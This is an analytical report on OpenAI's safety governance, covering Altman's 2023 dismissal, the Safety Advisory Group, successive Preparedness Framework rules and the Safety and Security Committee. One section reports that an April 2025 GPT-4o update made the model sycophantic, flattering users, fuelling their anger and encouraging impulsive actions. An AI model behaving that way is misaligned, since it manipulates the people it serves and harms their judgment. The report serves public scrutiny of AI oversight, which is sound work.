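Altman testified on 12 May 2026 and rejected the testimony that portrayed him as dishonest. "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson," he said, according to Ortutay and O'Brien (2026) in *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*. When Molo said that people Altman had done business with had called him deceptive and a liar, Altman replied that he had heard people say that, according to Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*. In these answers, he defended his character in general but did not explain what he told the directors in December 2022 or what he told Murati about Kwon.

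OpenAI told The New Yorker that the GPT-4 Turbo matter was "not a big deal". That may be right about the consequences, since the model was a revision of one the DSB had already seen, the DSB apparently reviewed it too, and nobody has traced any harm to the episode. But the comment leaves open whether Altman's statement was true. Rosie Campbell's point about precedent also applies. If a chief executive can get a minor model past review by citing legal advice that the lawyer never gave, the same method will work for a major one.

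### What the jury decided

In his lawsuit, Musk accused OpenAI, Altman, Brockman and Microsoft of betraying the nonprofit mission he had donated to support. The disputed safety approvals came up mainly as evidence about Altman's character. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* reports that Musk's lawyers used the testimony of Murati, Sutskever and Toner to attack Altman's credibility in cross-examination.

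The nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found that Musk had sued too late, according to *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Tabios, 2026). Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers then dismissed the case. Because Musk had missed the legal deadline, the jury did not have to decide whether Altman had misled anyone, and it made no finding about the DSB. The verdict was a legal victory for OpenAI, but it does not prove that Altman told the truth about the approvals or mean that a court accepted the testimony against him.

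Outsiders can examine these two episodes in detail largely because a very rich competitor sued. Before the trial, the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence, including parts of the depositions of Altman, Murati, Sutskever, Toner and McCauley. Neither OpenAI nor Microsoft had published anything comparable about how the DSB worked in practice.

### The full board as a review body

The DSB could not punish anyone for misreporting its decisions, but OpenAI's full board could do so by dismissing the chief executive. It dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, and its public statement accused him of hindering the directors' work by not being "consistently candid" with them.

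McCauley agreed in her deposition that six matters had contributed to Altman's dismissal. Three involved the DSB: the GPT-4 features, the test in India and the claim about GPT-4 Turbo. The others were the launch of ChatGPT without notice to the board, Altman's slowness in adding an AI safety expert to the board, and his allegedly false report that McCauley wanted Toner to leave. Toner told The Wall Street Journal in December 2023 that the dismissal was about a lack of trust and not about AI safety, according to Fortune (2023). McCauley's list is consistent with this. The directors had concluded that they could not rely on what Altman told them, some of which concerned safety review, but they were not alleging that a particular model was dangerous.

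The directors who removed Altman were able to do so partly because the board happened to have shrunk. By thezvi's count, it had earlier had nine members, including Altman and four directors loyal to him. Three of those allies then left and nobody replaced them. Sutskever, Toner, McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the chief executive of the question-and-answer site Quora, made up four of the remaining six directors, a majority they would not have had on a board of nine. Sutskever confirmed under oath that he had considered proposing Altman's removal for at least a year and had been waiting for a board on which the majority was "not obviously friendly" with him.

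Altman had a say in choosing the other directors. The board discussed several AI safety researchers as possible members, including Paul Christiano, who eventually joined in 2026. Toner testified that Altman generally preferred candidates from commercial startups and contributed significantly to a deadlock. In April 2023 he also suggested that D'Angelo leave because of a conflict of interest, though Toner said D'Angelo's business did not meet the directors' agreed definition of one. She thought Altman and Brockman were looking for an excuse to remove him because he had become more active in overseeing the company. Altman may have had honest business reasons for wanting other directors, but it is a poor arrangement for the person under review to help choose the reviewers.

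The dismissal lasted five days. The directors made Murati interim chief executive, but she quickly began working for Altman's return, and they replaced her with Emmett Shear, the former head of Twitch. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign and follow Altman to Microsoft, according to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI前CTO回忆奥特曼被罢免* (2026), a Chinese report based on Bloomberg's coverage. Altman then returned under a reconstituted board. Of the four directors who had voted against him, only D'Angelo kept his seat, according to Hetzner's *Former OpenAI board member reveals why Sam Altman was fired* (2024).

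### What defeated the directors

The immediate cause was that the staff could leave for Microsoft, and the directors could not stop them, even though they controlled the nonprofit that had the right to govern OpenAI. Microsoft was discussing hiring most of the company, and Heath reports a text message in which OpenAI's chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, put the cost of paying employees for their shares at $25 billion, or $29 billion with Sutskever's included. Zilis recalled Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, saying at the time that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them".

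By Marino and colleagues' reasoning, the staff's letter meant the directors would lose too much by replacing Altman. Most of the workforce would now leave over his dismissal, and no successor could be worth that unless the directors were prepared to see the company collapse. Toner apparently was prepared for that. Sutskever testified that when executives warned that the company's destruction would be inconsistent with its mission, she answered that it could be consistent with it. He disagreed, and signed the letter calling for Altman's reinstatement because he thought OpenAI would otherwise be destroyed. Since he was one of their four votes, the directors could not hold out by threatening to let the company collapse.

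The directors had also explained themselves badly. Toner said they acted by surprise because Altman would otherwise have done everything he could to undermine them, according to Silicon UK. Sutskever had similar fears and sent his memo by a form of disappearing email. Because of this secrecy, neither the staff nor Microsoft had heard the case against Altman when he was dismissed. According to thezvi's summary of Hagey, the directors did not even tell Murati why they had dismissed him, although much of their evidence came from her and they were counting on her support. Murati later testified that they "had not followed a process that could be trusted". Sutskever called the process rushed and blamed the directors' inexperience. Toner criticised Murati for waiting to see how things would turn out without realising that she would decide the outcome.

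thezvi attributes a good deal of the failure to bad execution, arguing that OpenAI could easily have carried on under another chief executive if events had gone differently. Toner puts more weight on employees being told that the only alternative to Altman's return was the end of the company. In The Economist in 2024, she and McCauley concluded more broadly that self-governance "cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives".

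The directors clearly made mistakes, and telling Murati their reasons might have changed the outcome. But I doubt better preparation would have been enough, because the company's structure forced them to act in secret. Altman sat on the board, ran the company and controlled most of what the directors learned about it, so they could hardly have prepared the staff and Microsoft for his removal without his finding out. Even if they had explained the dismissal well, employees would still have had valuable shares and a standing offer from Microsoft.

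Dismissing a chief executive is also a drastic response to a false statement about a review, so directors will put it off until many complaints have accumulated, as these directors did for almost a year. They could have taken smaller steps that might have been more useful, such as ordering the DSB to report to them directly or holding up a feature until they had seen the DSB's approval. No account mentions them trying either after December 2022.

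### The WilmerHale review

After Altman's return, the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate his dismissal. Bret Taylor, the board's new chair, and Larry Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, oversaw the investigation. According to a short summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm conducted dozens of interviews and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. WilmerHale found that a breakdown in trust led to the dismissal. It also found that the former directors acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct did not require his removal. The new board expressed full confidence in Altman, who rejoined it.

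When Toner repeated her allegations in May 2024, including that Altman had given directors inaccurate information about formal safety processes, OpenAI said it was "disappointed" that she kept returning to the subject. It cited a finding from the review that Altman's dismissal "was not based on concerns regarding product safety or security", as Fortune (2024) reports. Toner had said much the same about the dismissal. The review's finding concerns the directors' motive and does not settle whether Altman had misreported what the DSB approved.

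A full report might have settled that, but The New Yorker found that WilmerHale never wrote one and instead delivered its findings orally. Zilis testified that her greatest concern was that the firm did not tell the public what had really happened. She has children with Musk, and his lawyers represented her at the trial, so she was not a disinterested witness. But her complaint can be checked against OpenAI's summary, which does not mention the GPT-4 features, Kwon or the DSB.

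Taylor and Summers oversaw the investigation. McCauley testified that she had doubts about whether Taylor could make decisions about Altman impartially. Altman had earlier proposed Taylor as a director, and she recalled, with some uncertainty, that Taylor himself had raised his long acquaintance with Altman as a possible conflict. Sutskever, whom WilmerHale interviewed, said he had no reason to doubt the independence of either Taylor or Summers, but that he had been too removed from the investigation to judge its integrity.

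Companies have legitimate reasons to avoid a written report. Witnesses may speak more freely without one, and people suing the company could obtain it. OpenAI faced that risk, since Musk had first sued it in February 2024. These are better arguments against publishing a report than against writing one for the directors. Without a written report, a director who joined later would have to ask someone who had heard the briefing what WilmerHale had concluded about the approvals.

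## The Safety Advisory Group and the launch of GPT-4o

OpenAI published the first rules for its Safety Advisory Group (SAG) on 18 December 2023, a month after the directors had tried and failed to remove Altman. A year earlier, Toner had needed to ask for the documents showing what the DSB had approved. Under the new rules, the board would receive its documents "without needing to proactively ask". The chief executive would still make the final decision about every model, though the board could reverse it.

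### The 2023 rules

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) placed the SAG in the middle of a longer process. The Preparedness team, made up of technical staff, tested whether a model could contribute to a catastrophe. The tests covered four areas: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion, and autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act, spread or do AI research without human direction. In each area, a model got two scores on a scale from low to critical, one without safeguards and one with them. Findings then went through the following steps.

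1. The Preparedness team sent a monthly report to the SAG, the company's leadership and the board at the same time. If it thought something had to change, it included a case with the evidence.
2. The SAG assessed the case. Its chair, who had the last word within the group, forwarded it to the leadership with proposed next steps and reasons, and shared it with the board.
3. The leadership, defined as the chief executive or a person the chief executive designates, made the decision.
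4. The board could review the decision, demand more information, reverse it or order a different course.

The leadership appointed the SAG's members and chair in consultation with the board, and membership rotated every year. The leadership could also make decisions without the SAG, which, in OpenAI's words, "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". OpenAI did not limit this power to emergencies, for which the framework had a separate fast track.

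Two fixed limits restrained the leadership more than the SAG did. OpenAI could release a model only if its risk with safeguards was medium or lower, and could develop it further only if that risk was high or lower. A score above medium should therefore have stopped a launch, whatever anyone at the company wanted. However, the leadership also had the final say on changes to a model's official score. A chief executive who disliked a score could in principle have rejected it, and then only the board could have restored it.

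OpenAI illustrated the process with two imaginary cases. In one, a newly trained model scores high on persuasion. In the other, a better prompting technique leads the team to forecast critical cyber abilities within six months. In both cases, the leadership agrees with the SAG and the board overrules no one. An example in which the chief executive disagreed with the group would have been more useful.

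### A week of testing

GPT-4o was the first big new model to launch under these rules. OpenAI announced it on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. It handled speech and images as well as text, and OpenAI made it available to free ChatGPT users.

That July, The Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety tests into about a week to keep to the launch date. Unnamed sources told the paper that the company had invited staff to a launch party before testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of them said. A member of the Preparedness team, also unnamed, said a week was enough to complete the tests, but conceded that the timing was tight and said the company was rethinking how it ran them.

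OpenAI answered that the launch had been stressful for its teams but that it had skipped no step in its safety process, and that an earlier version of the model, already tested, was ready as a fallback. By OpenAI's account, another part of the testing took much longer. In a report published in OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, the company says that more than 100 outside adversarial testers, known as red teamers, who together spoke 45 languages, had access to versions of GPT-4o for several months before its release.

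The two timetables are compatible. External testers spent months testing unfinished versions of the model, at different stages of training and with different safeguards. The compressed week was for the framework's evaluations near the end. Early testing finds many problems, but it can't establish what the finished model will do, because its abilities and safeguards may change in the last few weeks.

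The Wall Street Journal published a harsher account in September 2024. Its sources recalled nine days of testing, twenty-hour working days and no time to double-check results. They also said that an analysis completed after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion. OpenAI's system card, published in August, almost three months after the launch, rated persuasion as borderline medium, which was within the limit for release, and the other three areas as low. Either the Journal's sources meant a stricter standard than the release limit, or they and the company disagreed about the result, and the published evidence does not show which.

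All of these accounts agree that OpenAI held a review for GPT-4o, which it had not done before testing GPT-4 in India. The complaint is that the company had in effect decided to launch GPT-4o before the review took place.

The party is weak evidence for that, because companies plan launches and launch parties in advance. It would be more useful to know what OpenAI would have done with a bad result, which is why the fallback matters. If the company was prepared to launch the earlier version instead, the tests could still have changed what the public received, even with the date fixed. But it is easy to claim afterwards that there was a fallback if nobody used it. OpenAI has not shown that the older version could do what the company planned to demonstrate on stage, or that anyone had agreed beforehand which results would make the company switch.

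A rushed review and a review with an assumed outcome are also different faults, and they need different remedies. Imagine that four weeks of tests would catch 80% of dangerous models and one week would catch 50%. If the leadership acts on every bad result, the short review still stops half of the dangerous models. If it acts on only one bad result in ten, the long review stops 8% and the short one 5%. More time for testers is worth a lot in the first company and almost nothing in the second. (The figures are invented, but the point does not depend on them.)

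The Post's sources evidently thought OpenAI was closer to the second company. I think the evidence supports a more limited conclusion, that the launch date determined how much time the testers had and that they should have had some say over it. None of these accounts reports what the SAG recommended or whether the directors saw the results before the launch. The board did not form its Safety and Security Committee until about two weeks after the launch.

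### What changed in April 2025

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced the first version on 15 April 2025. Under both versions, the SAG recommends, the chief executive or a delegate decides, and the board may reverse that decision. The new version also kept the sentence about the filibuster, but changed several other provisions.

| | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who appoints the SAG | Leadership, in consultation with the board | Leadership |
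| What the directors receive | Monthly reports and a copy of each case, without asking | The board's committee has "visibility into processes" and can require reports |
| Limit on release | Medium risk or lower, with safeguards in place | A model with High capability may go out if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Outside checks | Independent third parties audit the evaluations | Third parties test when OpenAI considers it warranted and feasible |
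| Persuasion | One of the four areas tracked | Outside the framework |

The change to what directors receive seems to me the most important for the SAG's authority. The committee can still get any document it asks for, but a member must know there is something to ask about. OpenAI may well keep sending the committee everything, but its published rules no longer require it to.

The new limit on release is easier to defend. OpenAI argues that its old method, which repeated the capability tests on a model with safeguards in place, was flawed. A model may be able to help make a weapon even when filters, monitoring and restricted access stop people from using it that way, so it makes sense to judge the safeguards separately. But what counts as "sufficiently" is a matter of opinion. Under the old rules, a SAG member could point to a test score and a fixed threshold. Now the member has to judge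 whether the safeguards are adequate, and the chief executive may disagree.

The 2025 version also states more clearly when it applies. It covers any new or updated deployment that could plausibly reach a danger threshold that existing safeguards do not address. OpenAI's examples include every frontier model it plans to release, important AI agents it uses only internally, and big changes to an existing model, such as letting customers fine-tune it. In doubtful cases the SAG, rather than the lawyers or the chief executive, decides whether the framework applies, though the chief executive can still go ahead without the SAG. Such a rule would have helped in the dispute over whether GPT-4 Turbo had to go to the DSB.

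Once a model is covered, the SAG receives a Capabilities Report and decides whether the model has crossed a threshold or needs deeper study, such as laboratory trials or testing by outside experts. If the model has crossed a threshold, the SAG then receives a Safeguards Report and can recommend release, request more evidence, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose other conditions. OpenAI asks it to keep its recommendations "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible" while still reducing the risk. Employees can find out whether the leadership has overruled the group by requesting a summary of the test results and the SAG's recommendations, though there are some exceptions for sensitive information.

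### When a competitor releases something riskier

The 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its safeguards if another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability but without comparable safeguards. This provision is based on marginal risk, the danger that OpenAI's own release adds to what already exists. If an attacker can get the same help from a rival's unguarded model, strict safeguards on OpenAI's model protect the public less and still inconvenience legitimate users.

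OpenAI set conditions for making this adjustment. It must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's and share information to support that claim.

These conditions are stricter than critics of such clauses might expect, and the public acknowledgement is particularly valuable because it would give outsiders a chance to object. But requiring OpenAI to keep stronger safeguards than its rival means little if the rival has almost none. If several companies adopted the same clause, each could weaken its safeguards until they were only slightly stronger than those of the least careful company, and each could truthfully claim that it had not added much to the total risk. The clause would slow the race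 to the bottom that OpenAI says it wants to avoid, but would not prevent it.

A rival's behaviour can also affect decisions in a less visible way. When the SAG judges whether safeguards are sufficient for an ordinary release, it must consider, among other things, the baseline risk from other companies' models. OpenAI did not require a public acknowledgement at that step, so a competitor's release could make a model look acceptable without OpenAI announcing that it had relaxed anything.

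### The update OpenAI withdrew

Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reported in its headline that OpenAI had removed persuasion from the framework. OpenAI said persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which requires thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It said it would address persuasion through its usage policies and investigations of misuse.

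Ten days later, on 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made the model sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April and in early May published an unusually frank account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*.

By that account, the update had done well in OpenAI's automated evaluations and in A/B tests, which give a new version to a small share of users and compare their reactions with everyone else's. But some of the specialists who try out each model by hand reported that its behaviour felt slightly off. None of the evaluations used to approve launches measured sycophancy, so the testers had no measurement to weigh against the favourable results. OpenAI chose to launch because users seemed to like the model, and later called this the wrong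 decision.

The favourable results were weaker evidence than they appeared. OpenAI had begun to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it believes weakened the influences that had kept flattery in check. The A/B tests also measured whether users liked the model. Because people often like flattery, a model trained to please them would be expected to pass. Only the testers were looking for something other than user approval.

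OpenAI did carry out this review, and its account does not suggest that the outcome was assumed. The decision-makers knew about the testers' doubts but gave them too little weight, so a better reporting line would not have helped. The testers lacked any right to delay the launch.

The company then promised to treat problems such as deception, unreliability and a bad personality as reasons to block a launch, even when it could not measure them exactly and the A/B tests looked good. It also planned to add an optional trial phase for volunteers, give more weight to testing by hand, and evaluate models for sycophancy. In principle this is a considerable change, but OpenAI did not say which person or body would decide whether a problem was serious enough to block a launch. If the same leaders who want to launch make that decision, testers can make a stronger case against a release but have no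 more power to stop it.

The SAG probably had no part in this update. Under the framework, an incremental update needs the group's attention only if the model's capabilities have increased unexpectedly, and flattery is not among the capabilities that OpenAI tracks. So although the update went to hundreds of millions of people, it did not call for review under the company's main process for severe risks.

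### The rules in late 2026

The April 2025 version still appears to govern the SAG. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) explains how the company complies with California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice. It refers readers to the 2025 rules for how OpenAI makes deployment decisions, and the SAG's recommendations still only inform the decision to accept a risk. The new framework's threshold for a serious risk is much lower, at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident, and it restores harmful manipulation to the list of risks. But OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and thinks that monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand, so it might still release an update like the one in April 2025.

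In the 2025 version, OpenAI committed to halt further development of any model with Critical capabilities, the highest level on the framework's scale, until it had specified adequate safeguards. The LessWrong post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* noted that OpenAI had not yet worked out what those safeguards were. The company expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

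On 7 August 2026, before it had updated its safety rules, OpenAI determined that Astra, then unreleased, might have Critical cyber capabilities. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) described the update as still planned, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the rewriting was under way. OpenAI paused some of its training and imposed stricter security, while smaller-scale work continued. On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model had reached the Critical level and judged its safeguards sufficient for release.

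This may have been a sound decision. OpenAI had delayed parts of the work and published substantial evidence about the safeguards. But the company was defining the standard for Critical models while deciding whether one of them met it. That is a difficult position for any reviewer, and more so for one whom the leadership appoints for a year at a time. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, describes a new alignment evaluation that can block a model from internal use. The overview does not mention the SAG or identify who approved the release.

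It is also somewhat unclear who now prepares the SAG's evidence. The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded the Preparedness team in July. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*. The 2023 rules gave that team many duties, including the monthly report to the directors. The 2025 rules require the reports on capabilities and safeguards but do not name a team to write them, so OpenAI could reorganise the work without breaking the rules.

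The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an outside assessment of AI companies, credits OpenAI with strong external testing and recommends that it remove the leadership's ability to override the SAG. The group's decisions would then be binding. The objection is that the SAG considers only severe risks, and somebody has to weigh these against the company's other goals and take responsibility for the result. A veto would also be weaker than it sounds while the chief executive chooses who holds it. I suspect that longer terms for members, appointment by the board's committee and sending a copy of every recommendation straight to the directors would be less dramatic but more effective changes.

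## How the chief executive left the Safety and Security Committee in 2024

OpenAI's board formed the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) on 28 May 2024, fifteen days after the company announced GPT-4o. Its members included Sam Altman, the chief executive, and five of his employees, and it could only make recommendations. On 16 September OpenAI announced a smaller committee, without Altman or any other executive, that had the authority to delay a release. The SSC was now formally much more independent, but it still learned about new models mainly from the people it oversaw.

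### The departures of May 2024

The board formed the committee at the end of a month in which Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's superalignment team, had both resigned. The team studied how to keep AI systems under human control if the systems become more capable than people, and OpenAI disbanded it after the two left. Leike wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". According to TIME, OpenAI was also facing criticism for asking departing employees to sign agreements not to disparage the company or forfeit their vested shares. OpenAI later said it had never enforced these terms and would remove them.

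The committee was to judge whether OpenAI's procedures were good enough, while the superalignment team had done research on an unsolved technical problem. Forming the committee therefore did nothing to replace the lost research. Some reporters still took it for a replacement. In *OpenAI announces new safety board after angering employees*, Morris (2024) wrote that Altman would lead a new team with the same charge as the one he had dismantled, although the committee's chair was Taylor.

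### Six of nine members from management

OpenAI (2024) initially named nine members to the committee. Four were directors: Taylor, Altman, D'Angelo and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony who had joined the board in March. The other five ran the parts of OpenAI that the committee would examine. Aleksander Madry led the Preparedness team, Lilian Weng led safety systems, John Schulman led alignment science, Matt Knight led security, and Jakub Pachocki was chief scientist.

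Six of the committee's nine members worked for OpenAI, five of them under Altman. If those six had voted together, they would have outvoted the three outside directors. Critics noticed this immediately, as the title of IT Brew's *OpenAI’s new safety board is mostly OpenAI executives* (2024) suggests.

There was a reasonable case for including staff on the committee. Its first task was to spend 90 days evaluating and developing OpenAI's safety processes, which the staff knew best. It also could not approve anything itself, only make recommendations to the full board. But the staff members were judging their own work in front of a chief executive who controlled their jobs.

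During the review, in July 2024, OpenAI removed Madry as head of Preparedness and moved him to work on AI reasoning, according to the newsletter Obsolete. No one has reported that the move was connected to what he said on the committee. A former senior employee told the newsletter that Madry had at one point been the only person in a safety role "who was empowered at all". Schulman left for the rival company Anthropic in August, and Weng left in November. By April 2025 only Knight and Pachocki were still in the same or similar posts.

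Two outside directors joined the committee over the summer, Paul Nakasone in June and Kolter in August. Nakasone is a retired general who had commanded US Cyber Command. OpenAI (2024) named the committee's directors when it announced Kolter's appointment but called the other members only "OpenAI technical experts", so it is unclear whether Madry and Schulman were still members. If all the original members had stayed, management would have had six of the eleven seats.

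### The 90-day review

Members of Congress questioned OpenAI while the committee worked. Five senators wrote to Altman in July. On 8 August, the day OpenAI announced Kolter's appointment, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Lori Trahan sent a longer letter (Warren and Trahan, 2024). They asked for a flowchart of OpenAI's safety review showing who could veto a release and when someone else could overrule that veto, and for a list of every time a product had bypassed safety protocols.

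In their letter, Warren and Trahan also raised Altman's conflicts of interest. Citing press reports, they put his investments at $2.8 billion or more, including some in companies that did business with OpenAI. His stake in Reddit had gained $69 million when OpenAI announced a deal to train on the site's content. He had also invested in RainAI, and OpenAI had signed a letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips from the startup. They argued that such holdings might give him more reason to release products quickly.

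I find that link rather loose, because a chip investment pays off through OpenAI's purchases and depends little on whether a particular model launches this month or next. Altman's job created a more direct conflict. Under the Preparedness Framework, he made the final decision on releases, which the board could reverse. He also sat on the committee that advised the board on safety, so he was in effect reviewing his own decisions.

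The 90 days ended on 26 August, and OpenAI published the results three weeks later, after the full board had considered them. OpenAI's *An update on our safety & security practices* (2024) describes recommendations in five areas, and the company was adopting all of them.

1. *Independent governance.* The SSC would become an independent oversight committee of the board, chaired by Kolter.
2. *Security.* OpenAI would restrict more tightly which employees could see sensitive information and add staff to its round-the-clock security operations. It was also considering an industry centre where AI companies could share information about threats.
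3. *Transparency.* It would look for more ways to explain its safety work.
4. *Outside organisations.* It would explore more independent testing of its models and work with government agencies, including Los Alamos National Laboratory.
5. *A single safety framework.* It would bring its rules for launching and monitoring models together, with "clearly defined success criteria" for launches. The SSC would approve this framework.

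OpenAI was already doing much of this. It had long published system cards, had reached its agreement with the US AI Safety Institute in August, and had reorganised its research, safety and policy teams. The section on transparency sets no deadline or standard that the company could fail to meet.

The first and fifth recommendations mattered more because they changed who decides. The fifth deserved more attention than it got. A committee that objects to a model a week before launch is setting its judgment against management's when a delay is most disruptive. If it has approved clear criteria months earlier, it can point to the one the model fails. This would only work if the criteria were specific, and the later change from a fixed risk score to safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" risk made them less so.

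OpenAI published the committee's remedies but not the problems it had found. In its September announcement, OpenAI praised the GPT-4o system card for its comprehensive detail but did not mention the test in India or the complaints about a week of rushed testing. The committee may have examined both in private, but if so, outsiders cannot learn what it concluded.

### The committee of September 2024

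| | 28 May 2024 | 16 September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Chair | Bret Taylor, chair of the full board | Zico Kolter, head of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University |
| Other outside directors | Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman | Adam D'Angelo, Nicole Seligman, Paul Nakasone |
| Management | Sam Altman and five staff | Nobody |
| Task | Recommend action to the full board on critical safety and security decisions | Oversee the safety and security processes behind model development and deployment |
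| Power over a release | None of its own | Delay, "along with the full board" |
| Outside advisers named | Rob Joyce, John Carlin | None |

The announcement does not mention Altman. Readers could tell he had left by comparing the two lists of members. When Obsolete later asked about his departure, OpenAI's spokesperson declined to comment. Morris (2024), in *Sam Altman is off of OpenAI’s new safety board*, interpreted his departure as a response to concerns about conflicts of interest. Quartz saw it as a likely attempt to restore confidence in OpenAI's governance after his failed dismissal in November 2023. Both explanations are plausible guesses, and it is not known whether Altman offered to leave or the other directors asked him to.

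Taylor's departure is harder to explain. He was not an OpenAI employee, so a committee independent of management could have kept him. Perhaps the directors wanted the chair of the full board to review the committee's recommendations without having helped make them. The committee lost its most influential member when he left.

The SSC's new power is ambiguous. OpenAI wrote that the committee "will, along with the full board, exercise oversight over model launches", including the authority to delay them. This could mean that either body can delay a release, or that the committee needs the board's support. The full board had nine directors at the time, so the four committee members would have needed one more vote for a majority.

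Later statements differ on how much power the committee has. OpenAI's *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, from February 2025, gives the committee the authority to delay a release and does not mention the full board. In an interview that November, Kolter said the committee could "request delays of model releases until certain mitigations are met" (O'Brien, 2025, *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*). A request is weaker than an order, although he may have chosen the word to be polite. He was speaking just after OpenAI's agreements with two state attorneys general, which he thought largely confirmed the authority the committee already had.

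A delay lasts until "safety concerns are addressed", but OpenAI did not specify who decides when that has happened. If the committee decides, it can hold a model back for as long as it is dissatisfied, which is nearly a veto. If management decides, the committee can only require it to pause the release and respond to the concerns.

It is also unclear which releases the committee hears about. Company leaders brief it on "major model releases", but the announcement does not define "major" or identify who decides which releases qualify. OpenAI's use of a similar label, "frontier model", in 2025 illustrates the problem. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April without a system card, explaining that the model was not a frontier model. Yet Obsolete points out that the company had released Deep Research, a web search tool, weeks before publishing a safety report that did call it a frontier model. It is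 not publicly known whether the committee was told about either release beforehand.

The announcement also does not explain how the committee relates to the other two bodies. In a letter of 31 July, Jason Kwon, by then OpenAI's chief strategy officer, had told senators that the deployment safety board would approve the deployment of models above a certain capability threshold. Warren and Trahan asked what the threshold was. Six weeks later, OpenAI described the new committee's role in launches without mentioning the deployment safety board or the Safety Advisory Group.

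### The review of o1

OpenAI has described only one of the committee's early reviews, that of o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering. The committee reviewed the safety evaluation results and the criteria OpenAI used to judge whether o1 was fit to launch. Checking the criteria was sensible, because a model can pass every test if the tests are too easy.

But the SSC probably did this review before it became independent. OpenAI released o1-preview, the first version, on 12 September. Four days later it wrote that the SSC "will become" independent, so the reviewing committee presumably still included Altman and some of his staff. Kolter had been a member for about five weeks. The announcement does not mention the committee asking for any changes or delays.

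The full version of o1 followed in December, and the new committee should have reviewed that one. OpenAI's February 2025 update reports that the American and British AI safety institutes tested both versions, but it describes the committee's part in releases only in general terms. Kolter declined to tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever had to halt a release or require changes to one, because its proceedings were confidential.

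Outsiders therefore do not even know how many objections the committee raised. Some secrecy is justified, because a committee discussing how a model might help somebody build a weapon cannot publish its minutes. It could still report how many releases it had reviewed and how many it had delayed. Paul Christiano, who joined the committee in September 2026, wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders can judge very little of the committee's first year by that standard.

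### What Altman's departure changed

After Altman left the committee, Kolter could set its agenda. Taylor had formally done so before, but a chief executive can steer a discussion without chairing it, because he knows which projects are coming and the others rely on him to explain them. The outside directors could now also talk among themselves, so if they suspected that a briefing had been too optimistic, as the directors of 2022 and 2023 came to suspect, they no longer had to raise it in front of the person who gave it.

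Staff could also, in principle, speak more freely to the committee without the chief executive on it, although they still work for him. OpenAI promised the committee "regular engagement" with representatives of its safety and security teams, which would give the directors a source of information besides the company's leaders. How useful this is depends on who picks the representatives and whether an executive sits in, and OpenAI has not explained either.

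OpenAI had also set up an anonymous hotline in March 2024 for employees to raise concerns about AI safety. Warren and Trahan asked how many of the reports had reached the board. The hotline would not help the committee much if reports went only to management.

Removing the staff members, however, meant that the people who ran the tests could no longer correct a misleading summary on the spot unless they had been invited to the meeting. The change was probably still worth making, by Adams and Ferreira's reasoning about separating advice from monitoring. The first committee tried to do both, while after September the SSC mainly monitored and the Safety Advisory Group gave the advice.

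### How independent the committee was

OpenAI could fairly call the committee independent by the usual standard for company boards, because none of its members was an executive. Tech.co's *Sam Altman Leaves OpenAI's Safety Committee but Accountability Still Questioned* (2024) criticized the committee for consisting of existing members of OpenAI's board, but board committees normally consist of directors, and outsiders without a board seat would have had less power over management. A better objection is that Altman remained a director, with a vote on the board that had created the committee and could presumably change its membership.

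Three of the four members (Seligman, Nakasone and Kolter) had joined the board after Altman's return. The fourth, D'Angelo, had voted to dismiss Altman in 2023 and is the only member known to have opposed him on something important.

Rosie Campbell, the former OpenAI safety researcher, testified in 2026 that the directors who arrived after the dismissal did not have "the same kind of safety experience" as the people they replaced (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Kolter's appointment partly addressed this concern. His research group had found automated ways to defeat language models' safeguards, and Taylor praised his "deep technical understanding" of AI safety when he joined. None of the committee's other three members had a background in AI safety research, so its ability to question a technical briefing depended heavily on him.

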